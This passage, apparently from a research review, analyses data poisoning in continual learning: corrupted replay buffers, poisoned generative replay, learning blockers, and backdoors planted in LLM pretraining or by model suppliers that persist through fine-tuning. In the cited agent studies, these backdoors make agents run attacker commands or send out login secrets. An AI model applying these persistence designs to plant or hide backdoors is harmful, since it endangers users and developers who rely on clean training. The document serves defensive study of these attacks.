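The result for ordinary training also suggests that moderate mislabelling should do limited harm, while mislabelling everything should be disastrous. A flexible classifier gets the lowest loss by matching the label proportions in its data. If 20% of the stored images of a digit have wrong labels, scattered at random, the best model gives those labels a total probability of 20%. Its top answer stays correct until some wrong label becomes more common than the right one. A network that memorises a small buffer will not follow this pattern exactly.

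### Replay can fail on clean data

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a model can forget an earlier task even with full replay, which keeps every old example, particularly when the accumulated noise of later tasks outweighs the useful signal in the earlier one. Learning the tasks with stronger signals first can help prevent this.

Replaying only some of the old examples can cause more forgetting than replaying none. For example, a linear model with parameters $(0,0,1)$ exactly fits two old examples, A and B, which have inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and correct output 0. A new example has input $(0.99,\,0.1,\,0.1)$ and also has correct output 0, but the model predicts 0.1. The learner moves to the nearest parameters that fit its training data, as in Evron and colleagues' analysis.

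| Training data | New parameters | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example only | (−0.10, −0.01, 0.99) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| New example and A | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |
| New example, A and B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Without replay, a small change to the first parameter is almost enough to fit the new example. Replaying A fixes that parameter at zero, so the learner has to use the other two. Because the new example's inputs for those parameters are small, the learner has to change them a lot, which ruins its prediction for B. All the data are clean, and the damage comes from a buffer that covers only part of the old task.

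How the learner uses replayed data also matters. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small instruction-following model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The model's original training data are not public, so they replayed text from another model's training data. When they trained the model to predict the next word of this text, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that the model had to learn another new distribution on top of Verilog. When they instead penalised changes in the model's predictions on the same text, forgetting almost disappeared. The same penalty worked equally well when they replayed text that the model had generated itself.

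A penalty of this kind takes its targets from the earlier model, so flipping labels in the buffer would not affect it. An attacker could still corrupt the stored inputs or the earlier model. Marek and colleagues used only clean data, so they tested neither attack.

### Pulling back and repeating

In linear regression, a buffer acts much like a regulariser. The squared error on the stored examples can be written as

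$$\tfrac12\sum_{i\in B}\left(x_i^\top w-y_i\right)^2=\tfrac12\,(w-w_B)^\top X_B^\top X_B\,(w-w_B)+\text{constant}$$

where $X_B$ holds the stored inputs and $w_B$ is the set of parameters that fits the buffer best. This has the same form as the penalty in Hu and Duan's general update, with $X_B^\top X_B$ in place of $H_t$. The difference is that a regulariser pulls the learner towards its previous parameters, which contain the effects of any earlier attack. A buffer pulls it towards $w_B$, and if the stored examples are clean, no earlier attack has moved that point.

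Replaying corrupted examples pulls the model in the wrong direction during every later task. In Hu and Duan's settings for iCaRL on CIFAR-100, there are 100 tasks of 500 images, the learner makes ten passes over each task, and the buffer holds 500 images. If an attacker corrupts one image in the first task and it stays in the buffer, it could be replayed in all 99 later tasks.

| What happens to the corrupted image | Passes during its own task | Passes during later tasks | Total |
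|---|---|---|---|
| It never enters the buffer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| It enters the buffer and random replacement decides how long it stays | 10 | about 52 on average | about 62 |
| It stays in the buffer to the end | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The middle row assumes that the buffer is always a uniform random sample of all past images. At the start of task $t$ an old image is then in the buffer with probability $1/(t-1)$, and adding up these probabilities over the remaining 99 tasks gives 5.2 tasks, or 52 passes. For an image from task 50 the average is only about seven later passes. (iCaRL does not sample at random. It chooses images whose average features are close to the average of their class.)

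Replay therefore gives an attacker who can only corrupt training data about a sixfold advantage on average, even in the first task. The advantage is 100-fold for an attacker who can keep an image in the buffer. Clean images benefit from the same repetition, which is why small buffers work.

### Ten corrupted tasks or a hundred

Hu and Duan compared iCaRL with EWC in their two main attack settings. iCaRL did better than EWC when the attacker shifted the inputs in ten of the 100 tasks, but much worse when the attacker added carefully aimed zero-mean noise to every task.

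They attribute the first result to the clean images in the buffer, which limit how far the learner drifts in the attacker's direction while it trains on a corrupted task. On CIFAR-100, the buffer is as large as a task, so about half the training images come from it. On CIFAR-10, the buffer holds only 100 images, a sixth of the training images, yet iCaRL also beat EWC there.

They attribute the second result to the lack of a regularisation term in their version of iCaRL. The attacker looks for the features the model is most sensitive to, and without a regularisation penalty, noise in those features moves the parameters further.

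The one-parameter model suggests a related cause. If the learner has no penalty and gives equal weight to the newest task's number and the buffer average, the newest task always has a weight of one half, compared with $1/T$ in the EWC-like running average. The table compares the two after 100 tasks, ignoring natural noise. In the last column, the buffer holds equal amounts of data from every earlier task, including corrupted ones.

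| Attack | Running average | Replay, clean buffer | Replay, buffer from all earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks shifted by 10, last task clean: error | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ten tasks shifted by 10, last task among them: error | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Noise of variance 100 in every task: squared error | 1.0 | 25 | 25.3 |

If only a tenth of the tasks are corrupt, the replay learner usually has a clean newest task and recovers at once, while the running average keeps the accumulated shift. If every task is noisy, half of the newest noise always reaches the estimate. The model reproduces both observed results, and in the third row corrupting the buffer hardly matters. But the model exaggerates the effect, because iCaRL started each task from its existing parameters and made only ten passes over the data, so it did not completely forget what it had learned before.

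The experiments do not separate these causes. When every task contains noise, the buffer also fills with noisy images, so iCaRL had no penalty, a corrupted memory and a large weight on the newest task at the same time. A run with a protected clean buffer would have isolated the effect of the corrupted memory, and a run with an added penalty would have isolated the effect of lacking one. The noise also differed between methods because the attacker tailored it to each learner's weaknesses. The results support the claim that this form of replay is fragile when every task is attacked, but they do not show that the missing penalty is the reason.

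Nor do they say much about forgetting, because nearly all the classes kept appearing and the buffer had little to preserve.

### Wrong labels in the buffer

Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, measured the harm from mislabelled stored examples, which few others had studied at the time. They focused mainly on ordinary labelling mistakes. Their learner, DER++, stores each image with its label and the network's outputs at the time, and trains the network to reproduce both. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and used a buffer of 500 images. Each image entering the buffer had some probability of being given a random label from the current task.

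The LiDER method adds a penalty that limits how much the network's output can change when a stored image changes slightly. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

| Probability of a new label | DER++ | DER++ with LiDER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| Probably 1% | 36.1% | 38.1% |
| Probably 10% | 31.4% | 35.5% |
| Probably 25% | 28.7% | 30.8% |

The paper gives the three rates as 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.25%. But 0.25% of 500 images is about one image, which could hardly cause a drop of eight percentage points, so the figures are probably fractions with a stray percent sign.

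Training on the same tasks with no protection reached 9.3%. This suggests that a buffer with a quarter of its labels wrong still provided about 70% of the benefit of a clean one. That fits the prediction that the right label survives as long as it remains the most common. DER++ may also have been unusually resistant, because the mislabelling did not change the stored outputs.

LiDER reduced the damage at the middle rate from 5.8 points to 3.7. At the highest rate, the network lost about 8.4 points with or without LiDER, so the smoother version kept its original lead but was no more robust.

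Bonicelli and colleagues attribute the harm to overfitting. In a second test, they tried to identify which first-task images were in the buffer, using only the final network's confidence in classifying slightly altered copies of each image. This was easier with smaller buffers. The network had closely fitted the stored images, and it would do the same with a mislabelled one.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort internet traffic records into harmless traffic and seven types of attack. The network learned the eight classes two at a time, and the replay buffer kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records of each class. After each task, an attacker with write access to the buffer replaced every stored label with a random wrong one.

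| Buffer | Final accuracy | Average F1 score over the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.95% | 0.996 |
| 1% of records, all labels flipped | 0.53% | 0.207 |
| 5% of records, all labels flipped | 0.52% | 0.224 |
| 10% of records, all labels flipped | 0.52% | 0.208 |
| No replay | 0.52% | 0.001 |

The F1 score combines the share of a class's records that the model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that class. Averaging the score over classes stops harmless traffic, which makes up 77% of the records, from dominating the result.

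In Ariffin and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned model seems to have learned the last task but forgotten the earlier ones. The last task's two classes make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test records, or 0.52%, so a model that got only those right would have the accuracy they observed. The average F1 of 0.207 over eight classes, a total of about 1.66, is also consistent with a model that recognises the last two classes well and gets the other six almost entirely wrong. Ariffin and colleagues instead conclude that the model can no longer learn even the current task and puts nearly everything into one class. But their measure compares overall accuracy with that of joint training, so forgetting the old classes is enough to raise it. The unprotected model, by contrast, does seem to have put nearly everything into one class.

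Replaying the buffer therefore trained the network to mislabel old traffic. The flipped labels were always wrong, so none of the stored examples had the correct label.

The size of the buffer made no difference because wrong labels on old traffic were in the majority at every size. Even the 1% buffer holds about 6,800 records, while the last task has only 3,545 training records. The new data also contained no examples of the old classes to contradict the wrong labels. The test would have been more informative if it had varied the share of flipped labels, which stayed at 100%. It also used only one dataset and one random seed.

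Such a collapse is hard to miss, but a subtler attack on the same buffer gave some stored records unusual packet timings and labelled them harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, so a developer who monitored only that figure would probably not have noticed that the network had learned to classify attack traffic with the same timings as harmless. Sharshar and colleagues found that interfering with which stored examples the learner replays also lowers final accuracy, so an insider does not need to change the examples themselves.

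### Poisoning a generator before the next task arrives

Generative replay stores no examples to tamper with, so an attacker can corrupt the generator's imitations of a task only during that task, while the generator is learning it.

Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, designed an attack for this situation, meant to let the model learn the current task normally but forget it as soon as the next one begins. By then, the developer no longer has the original data. The attacker cannot see future tasks, so it cannot tune the poison by simulating later training. It also has only one chance to poison each generator, because the learner keeps a separate one for each task.

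Flipping labels alone would make the attack easy to detect. When Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels on Split MNIST, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onwards. Their attack instead pairs each wrong label with a faint pattern in the image. A second network, trained by the attacker, creates a different pattern for every image. The classifier learns to give the wrong answer only when such a pattern is present, so it passes a test on clean images.

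The generator cannot reproduce the attacker's varied patterns well, so its imitations tend to lose the pattern but keep the wrong label. In the next task, the classifier trains on these imitations and learns the wrong labels for ordinary-looking images. A fixed white square in the corner would not work for this attack because the generator copies it faithfully. In one test, the attacker put patterns on 90% of the training images. About 90% of the generated images contained the pattern when it was a fixed square, but only about 40% did when the patterns varied.

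The attacker trains substitutes for the victim's classifier and generator, so it does not need access to either. The second column of the table gives the share of images with both a pattern and a wrong label. The attacker gives a further 5% to 15% of the images a pattern made for a different image and leaves their labels correct, so that the classifier will react only when a pattern matches its image.

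| Dataset | Wrongly labelled images | Accuracy on past tasks after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 25% | about 25% |
| Split MNIST | 15% | about 30% |
| Split MNIST | 5% | above 70% |
| Split MNIST, substitute classifier of a different design | 5% | about 35% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 25% | 0% |

Accuracy on the current task stayed high on Split MNIST, and on Split CIFAR-10 it matched the accuracy of training without replay. Without replay, accuracy on past tasks fell to zero on both datasets. The attack on Split CIFAR-10 therefore removed the generator's entire benefit.

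In the two results at 5%, the attacker who knew less about the victim's classifier did far more damage, the opposite of what one would expect. The accuracies fluctuated during training, so the difference may reflect variation between runs, and either figure alone is weak evidence of what a small budget can do. The lower accuracy is easier to believe given the *PACOL* experiments, where flipping 1% of labels made a learner with generative replay forget most of the first digit task.

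Lost patterns and retained labels do not fully explain the size of the effect. If a quarter of the labels in a task are wrong, a classifier that followed the majority would still answer correctly. Kang and colleagues found that the share of wrongly labelled imitations was not high. They point out that the poison also degrades the images, because the generator learns to draw a "1" partly from pictures of other digits and turns the patterns into random noise. This might leave the classifier with too few good imitations to learn from, but the experiments do not separate the effect of degraded images from that of wrong labels.

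Filtering the imitations helped only a little. A one-class SVM that discarded 15%, 25% or 35% of them left accuracy on past tasks below 50%. The same type of filter easily caught real images with flipped labels, so the generator's imperfections seem to hide the poison.

### When replay lowers the worst-case error

Hu and Duan leave replay to future work, so their theorems give no error rate for it. The one-parameter model can at least show which conditions matter. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the buffer in the loss, $\rho$ the corrupted share of the buffer, and $\Delta$ the largest shift the attacker can apply. The error after the newest task is at most

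$$(1-\lambda)\Delta+\lambda\rho\Delta\quad\text{if that task is corrupt,}\qquad \lambda\rho\Delta\quad\text{if it is clean.}$$

A learner with neither replay nor a penalty would have an error of $\Delta$ during the attack and zero after it. Replay therefore lowers the error during an attack if part of the buffer is clean, and raises it afterward if part of the buffer is corrupt. If the attacker can corrupt the newest task, the worst-case error occurs during the attack, and replay lowers it. If the attacker can corrupt only the buffer, as in Ariffin and colleagues' experiment, replay creates an error that would not otherwise exist.

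That comparison assumes that all tasks share the same ground truth. In class-incremental learning, a learner without replay often forgets the old classes anyway, so even a badly corrupted buffer can do little further damage. This is why flipping every label in the intrusion-detection test reduced accuracy only to the level of no replay. The risk is greater when old data would recur even without replay. When Ariffin and colleagues included harmless traffic in every task, a network without replay finished with 77% accuracy, so a poisoned buffer could be substantially worse than no buffer in that setting. They tested their attacks only in the setting where old classes never return.

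Whether replay does better than a regularised learner depends on how much weight the newest task receives. With a clean buffer, a running average has the smaller worst-case error whenever the corrupted share of all tasks is below $1-\lambda$. A developer can reduce the newest task's influence by giving the buffer more weight as the sequence grows, but this slows the learning of each new task. If the buffer had 99 times the weight of the newest task, the third row of the earlier table would look like the running average.

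Replay helps most clearly when the developer filled the buffer before the attack and has kept it out of the attacker's reach. Under a shared truth, 500 clean stored numbers with a standard deviation of 1 give an estimate that is typically off by 0.045, and nothing in later tasks can change it. A learner with this buffer can stay accurate even if an attacker shifts every later task, which no choice of $H_t$ alone can guarantee. If the attack starts with the first task, the buffer contains the same shift as the rest of the data and offers no protection.

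Most buffers fall between these extremes because they take in examples from each new task. A developer who detects a corrupted task and restores the earlier parameters must therefore also remove that task's examples from the buffer, or retrain any generator that learned from them. Otherwise the next round of replay will reintroduce the corruption into the restored model.

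## Whether planted corruption lasts, and whether it blocks later learning

Some attackers need their corruption to take effect long after the model has trained on it, for example to use a backdoor after the model has learned several more tasks, or to stop the model from learning a future task. Forgetting can help the defender, because later clean training can erase a backdoor much as it erases what the model learned from an old task.

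### One poisoned task can plant a backdoor

In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) trained networks on five tasks of handwritten digits, with a different rotation angle for each task. In every task after the first, the attacker put a pattern too faint for people to see on 1% of the training images and labelled those images as zeros. When the attacker put the same pattern on test images from the first task, accuracy on that task fell from 88.2% to 9.7% with EWC and from 95.5% to 11.6% with generative replay. The test zeros had no pattern, so a score near 10% means the network classified almost all the other digits as zeros.

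Nearly all the test images that produced the low scores contained the trigger, so the scores measure the backdoor. The network may still have recognised ordinary images from the first task, although Umer and Polikar describe the attack as making the network forget that task.

In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) poisoned only the last task, and only 1% of its data. Accuracy on the first task's triggered images fell to 10% with EWC and 11% with generative replay, almost the same as with four poisoned tasks, so poisoning more tasks adds little once one task has linked the trigger to the label. On two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10 and from photographs of house numbers, the backdoor worked on 98% to 100% of triggered images.

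Neither study shows whether the backdoor would last. In the first, the attacker added new poisoned data in every task until the end. In the second, training stopped right after the poisoned task.

### Ordinary backdoors fade as new tasks arrive

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted backdoors in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks and kept the other four clean, using a network trained with Learning without Forgetting. Three existing attacks became much less effective as the network learned more tasks, averaging 73% to 75% success over all five. Guo and colleagues conclude that such attacks fail after two or three new tasks, and they show example images for which this is true. Their averages suggest a slower decline overall, since three tasks of complete success followed by two of complete failure would average only 60%.

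They then designed two attacks to last, which averaged 90% and 92% in the same test. Both require more than access to data. In one, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss in every task. In the other, the attacker controls the whole training process for a single task, puts triggers on about 5% of its images, and concentrates the backdoor in the neurons that matter most for that task. Those neurons change little during later tasks. In one experiment, their weights moved by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. A backdoor placed in random neurons began to fail at the second task.

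Guo and colleagues tested the single-task attack on six continual learning methods, two networks and three datasets. Its average success rate was about 90%, and the lowest was 82%. When they planted the backdoor in later tasks instead of the first, success fell by less than two percentage points per task on average. These tests used the easier task-incremental setting, in which EWC and similar methods forget little. The results do not show whether the backdoor would survive the much heavier forgetting of class-incremental learning, or whether an attacker who can only alter data could plant a backdoor that lasts as long.

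### How many documents does a language model need to see?

Developers also train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and perform particular tasks. Developers usually control the post-training data closely but cannot check every web page used in pretraining, so an attacker may find it easier to poison the pretraining data and hope that the backdoor survives post-training.

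Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker may not need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large web collection. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the largest more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

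The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

In a running average, by contrast, 20 times more clean data would reduce the effect of the same corruption by a factor of 20. The results probably differ because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so extra clean documents don't teach the model how to respond to it, whereas every clean task in the one-parameter model directly reduces the corruption's effect.

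Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random throughout pretraining, so the models kept training on them until near the end. To see what happens when the poison stops, they separately tested a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The backdoor worked almost every time at first, then slowly weakened over at least 1,700 steps of clean training. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training.

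Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that test on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The attacker could only add documents to the pretraining data. The backdoor was meant to make the finished model, an assistant that types commands on a user's computer, run a command the attacker chose. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training.

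In the 4-billion-parameter model, the most successful version of the backdoor worked on 92.0% of triggered prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The final figures for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. These rates count a prompt as a success if the model produced the harmful command in at least one of 32 tries. A model that had an independent 8% chance of producing the command on each try would score about 93%. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who gets many chances, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor works on a single try.

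The number of documents also mattered far more here than in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A share of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with a weaker type of trigger and a single training run at each level:

| Poisoned documents (approximate) | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor survived |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 1.4% |

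The two lowest figures are too close to rank. They suggest that a trace of the backdoor, but no more, can survive even with 2,500 documents. So 250 documents can plant a simple behaviour that researchers measure during pretraining, but there is no comparable evidence that a few hundred can plant a harmful action that survives post-training. The studies also differ in the behaviour, the trigger and the measure of success, so they do not show which difference matters most.

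The attack's final success rate also depends on the style of the poisoned documents, not just their number. In a 4-billion-parameter model, with the same trigger and 0.1% of the text poisoned, one style had a final success rate of 92.7% and another had 3.2%.

### What later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning remove

Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. For example, Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) cite this as an example of the practice, not of an attack, in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They studied what happens if the supplier plants a backdoor in a model and the developer then trains it on clean data.

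The models were software-engineering assistants with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made them send secret login details to the attacker, and at first it worked on every test input that contained the trigger. The developer then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of solved programming tasks for 3,000 updates, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded good solutions. The table shows the success rates for the ordinary backdoor and for one the attacker had trained further to make it last.

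| Model | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Built to last, after fine-tuning | Built to last, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost nothing more. In another test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point, the backdoor's success rate rose during reinforcement learning from 6% to 12% in one model and from 34% to 42% in another. Each figure comes from 100 inputs, so these increases could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning was also much shorter than fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show whether it preserves backdoors because of how it works or because there was so little of it.

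The largest model solved 33.7% of a set of real programming problems before the attack and 6.7% after the attacker planted the ordinary backdoor. A developer who knew the original score would have had good reason to reject the backdoored model.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can replace a backdoor's harmful action while the model still recognises the trigger. A test that checks only for the original action would miss this, so a low attack success rate does not prove that later training has removed the backdoor completely.

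All these results come from models that researchers attacked. They show how backdoors respond to later training, but not how often attackers plant them in deployed systems that keep learning from user data.

### Do methods against forgetting also protect the backdoor?

Whether a clean training step weakens a backdoor depends on how the two kinds of learning interact. Let $L_b(w)$ be the model's loss on triggered inputs when the attacker's desired output counts as correct, so a low value means a strong backdoor. If $g_b$ is the gradient of this loss and $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data, a clean step of size $\eta$ from $w$ to $w'$ gives approximately

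$$L_b(w')\approx L_b(w)-\eta\,g_b^\top g_c$$

A training step on clean data weakens the backdoor if the product $g_b^\top g_c$ is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive, even though none of the clean examples contain the trigger. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Zhan and colleagues found that the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor's gradient was −0.079 for the ordinary backdoor and +0.016 for the one built to last. The backdoor's initial strength also mattered. Among variants with clean-gradient components close to zero, the initially weakest kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%.

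Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used the same idea to design a backdoor called P-Trojan. The attacker trained a small language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and to refuse to answer when a trigger appeared. A user then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews, and afterwards on programming and mathematics while replaying clean reviews. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the success rates were:

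| Backdoor | At release | After clean film reviews | After programming and mathematics, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger chosen for initial success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct edit of the parameters | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replay evidently does not protect every backdoor, because the fixed trigger's success rate stayed at zero. The trigger chosen for initial success recovered slightly in this model, but in two smaller models its success rate dropped from 91% to 15% and from 77% to 29% during the last stage. Cui and colleagues did not run these attacks without replay, so replay may still have slowed the decline. The directly edited backdoor lasted without any special design, but it worked only about half the time from the start.

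The P-Trojan experiments compared training with and without protection against forgetting. The table shows results after the programming and mathematics stage. The last row is for a user who froze some of the parameters.

| Later training | Backdoor success | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| Replay of clean film reviews | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
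| Some parameters frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

This is the most direct evidence that methods for preventing forgetting can preserve planted behaviour. The replayed reviews contained no triggers, so they did not teach the backdoor again. They kept the model close to parameters that worked well for clean reviews, and the attacker built the backdoor to depend on the same parameters. But the comparison covers only one model and one backdoor, which the attacker designed to benefit from clean training.

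Guo and colleagues' experiments are less informative on this question because they did not include an unprotected network. Their single-task attack succeeded about equally often against regularisation and replay, averaging 90.6% and 90.7% on the smaller network. However, the attacker used a larger share of the important neurons against replay methods, so the similar averages do not show that the two kinds of protection preserve a backdoor equally well.

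*BadGCL* (2026) makes a theoretical argument for the link in learners that work with graphs (networks of connected items). It gives an upper bound on the backdoor's loss that stays low as long as later training preserves clean knowledge of the first task and changes the parameters only a little. According to the paper, regularisation, replay and parameter isolation all keep parameter changes small. This is doubtful as a general rule for replay, because Guo and colleagues measured an average parameter change of 9.52 on Split MNIST for A-GEM, a replay method, compared with 3.93 for EWC. A replay learner can keep its old predictions while its parameters change a lot, and the bound is then much weaker.

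Together, the data suggest that protection against forgetting preserves a backdoor if the backdoor relies on the same parameters as the clean task, but that an ordinary backdoor can fade even while accuracy on the old task stays high. Developers therefore cannot treat high accuracy on old tasks as evidence that a backdoor is gone.

Checking inputs as they arrive may help, but false alarms can be a problem. A detector that Cui and colleagues tested on P-Trojan caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If one input in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about 1% of flagged inputs would be real attacks.

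### Corrupting one task to block another

A learning blocker has to make a later task harder to learn even though that task's data are clean. Kluss and Bunzel tested this in 4,480 training runs, half of them without an attack for comparison. Each sequence had ten tasks with one class per task, always in the same order.

The MNIST experiments used only iCaRL. One attack gave every image of a digit the label of a later digit, so a network might train on 2s labelled as 9s before it trained on real 9s. Accuracy on the later digit was up to 62 percentage points lower than in a clean run. The size of the drop had no clear relation to the number of tasks between the two digits.

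Distance did seem to matter when the attack swapped images instead of labels, so that the network might see 9s labelled as 2s. The attack did the most damage when the corrupted task came first and the later digit came much later, with a drop of 60 points for zeros and nines. It was weakest when the two tasks were close together. The corruption had an effect even after eight clean tasks. However, the longest distances are possible only if the corrupted task comes early, and the order of the digits never changed, so the results cannot separate the effect of distance from that of early corruption or particular pairs of digits.

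The buffer may also explain why the corruption lasted, since it could have kept the corrupted images through all the clean tasks. A learner without a buffer might have forgotten them, but Kluss and Bunzel did not test one on MNIST.

If the network trained on all the data together, with the same 2s labelled as 9s, it should still recognise the real 9s, which would have the right label, and make its mistakes on the 2s. The damage to the 9s therefore seems to depend on learning in sequence. If images of 9s appear under both labels about equally often, however, even a jointly trained network could do little better than guess between the two. Much of the damage from swapping images may therefore have nothing to do with continual learning.

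On CIFAR-10, Kluss and Bunzel placed the corrupted task immediately before the victim task, except when they corrupted the victim task itself. They also added attacks that use the model's gradients to make small changes to the images. Some of these attacks move the images towards the other task's class, and others move them away from it. The table shows the effect on victim task accuracy over eight pairs of tasks.

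| Corruption | DER | ER-ACE | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier task gets the victim's label | Down by up to 40 points | Large drops, with one exception | Large drops, with one exception |
| Earlier task gets the victim's images | About the same, higher in the first pair | Lower in some pairs | Lower in some pairs |
| Earlier images pulled towards the victim's class | About the same | Slightly lower in 5, over 20 points higher in 1 | Higher in 5, lower in 3 |
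| Earlier images pushed away from the victim's class | Lower in 4, much higher in 1 | Mostly the same, much higher in 1 | Much higher in 2, much lower in 1 |
| Victim's own images changed | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

The results in the last row are the most dramatic but the least informative about continual learning, because an attacker who corrupts the victim task itself is doing ordinary data poisoning, which could also harm a network that learns only one task. The results are still surprising because the attacks changed fewer than half of the 5,000 images in each task, while the blurring attack by Pawlak and colleagues had to alter nearly all the images.

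Kluss and Bunzel used a moderate budget for each changed image, limiting the total change to a distance of 6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 0.11 per number in a CIFAR-10 image, close to the smaller limit in the BrainWash experiments.

When the gradient-based changes came one task earlier, the results were mixed and often helped the victim. The pushing attack reduced accuracy by about 10 points at most, apart from a few outliers in both directions. It also produced negative forgetting, which Kluss and Bunzel take as a sign that such changes can reduce forgetting. A simpler explanation is that the network had learned little of the corrupted task and so had little to forget, since the attack lowered accuracy on that task by up to 70 points.

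This damage also weakens the claim that learning blockers are hard to notice because they target tasks that have not arrived yet. Testing the model on clean images of the corrupted class would reveal most of the effective attacks. When all the 2s are labelled as 9s, the developer could also see that the class 9 has appeared too early.

The two attacks that swap labels or images corrupt a whole task, and Kluss and Bunzel leave corrupting a smaller share of a task to future work. The "bait" attack by Pawlak and colleagues is better evidence of what a more limited attacker can do. It blurred images in only half the classes of one task and used neither the model nor any future data, yet it also lowered accuracy on later tasks.
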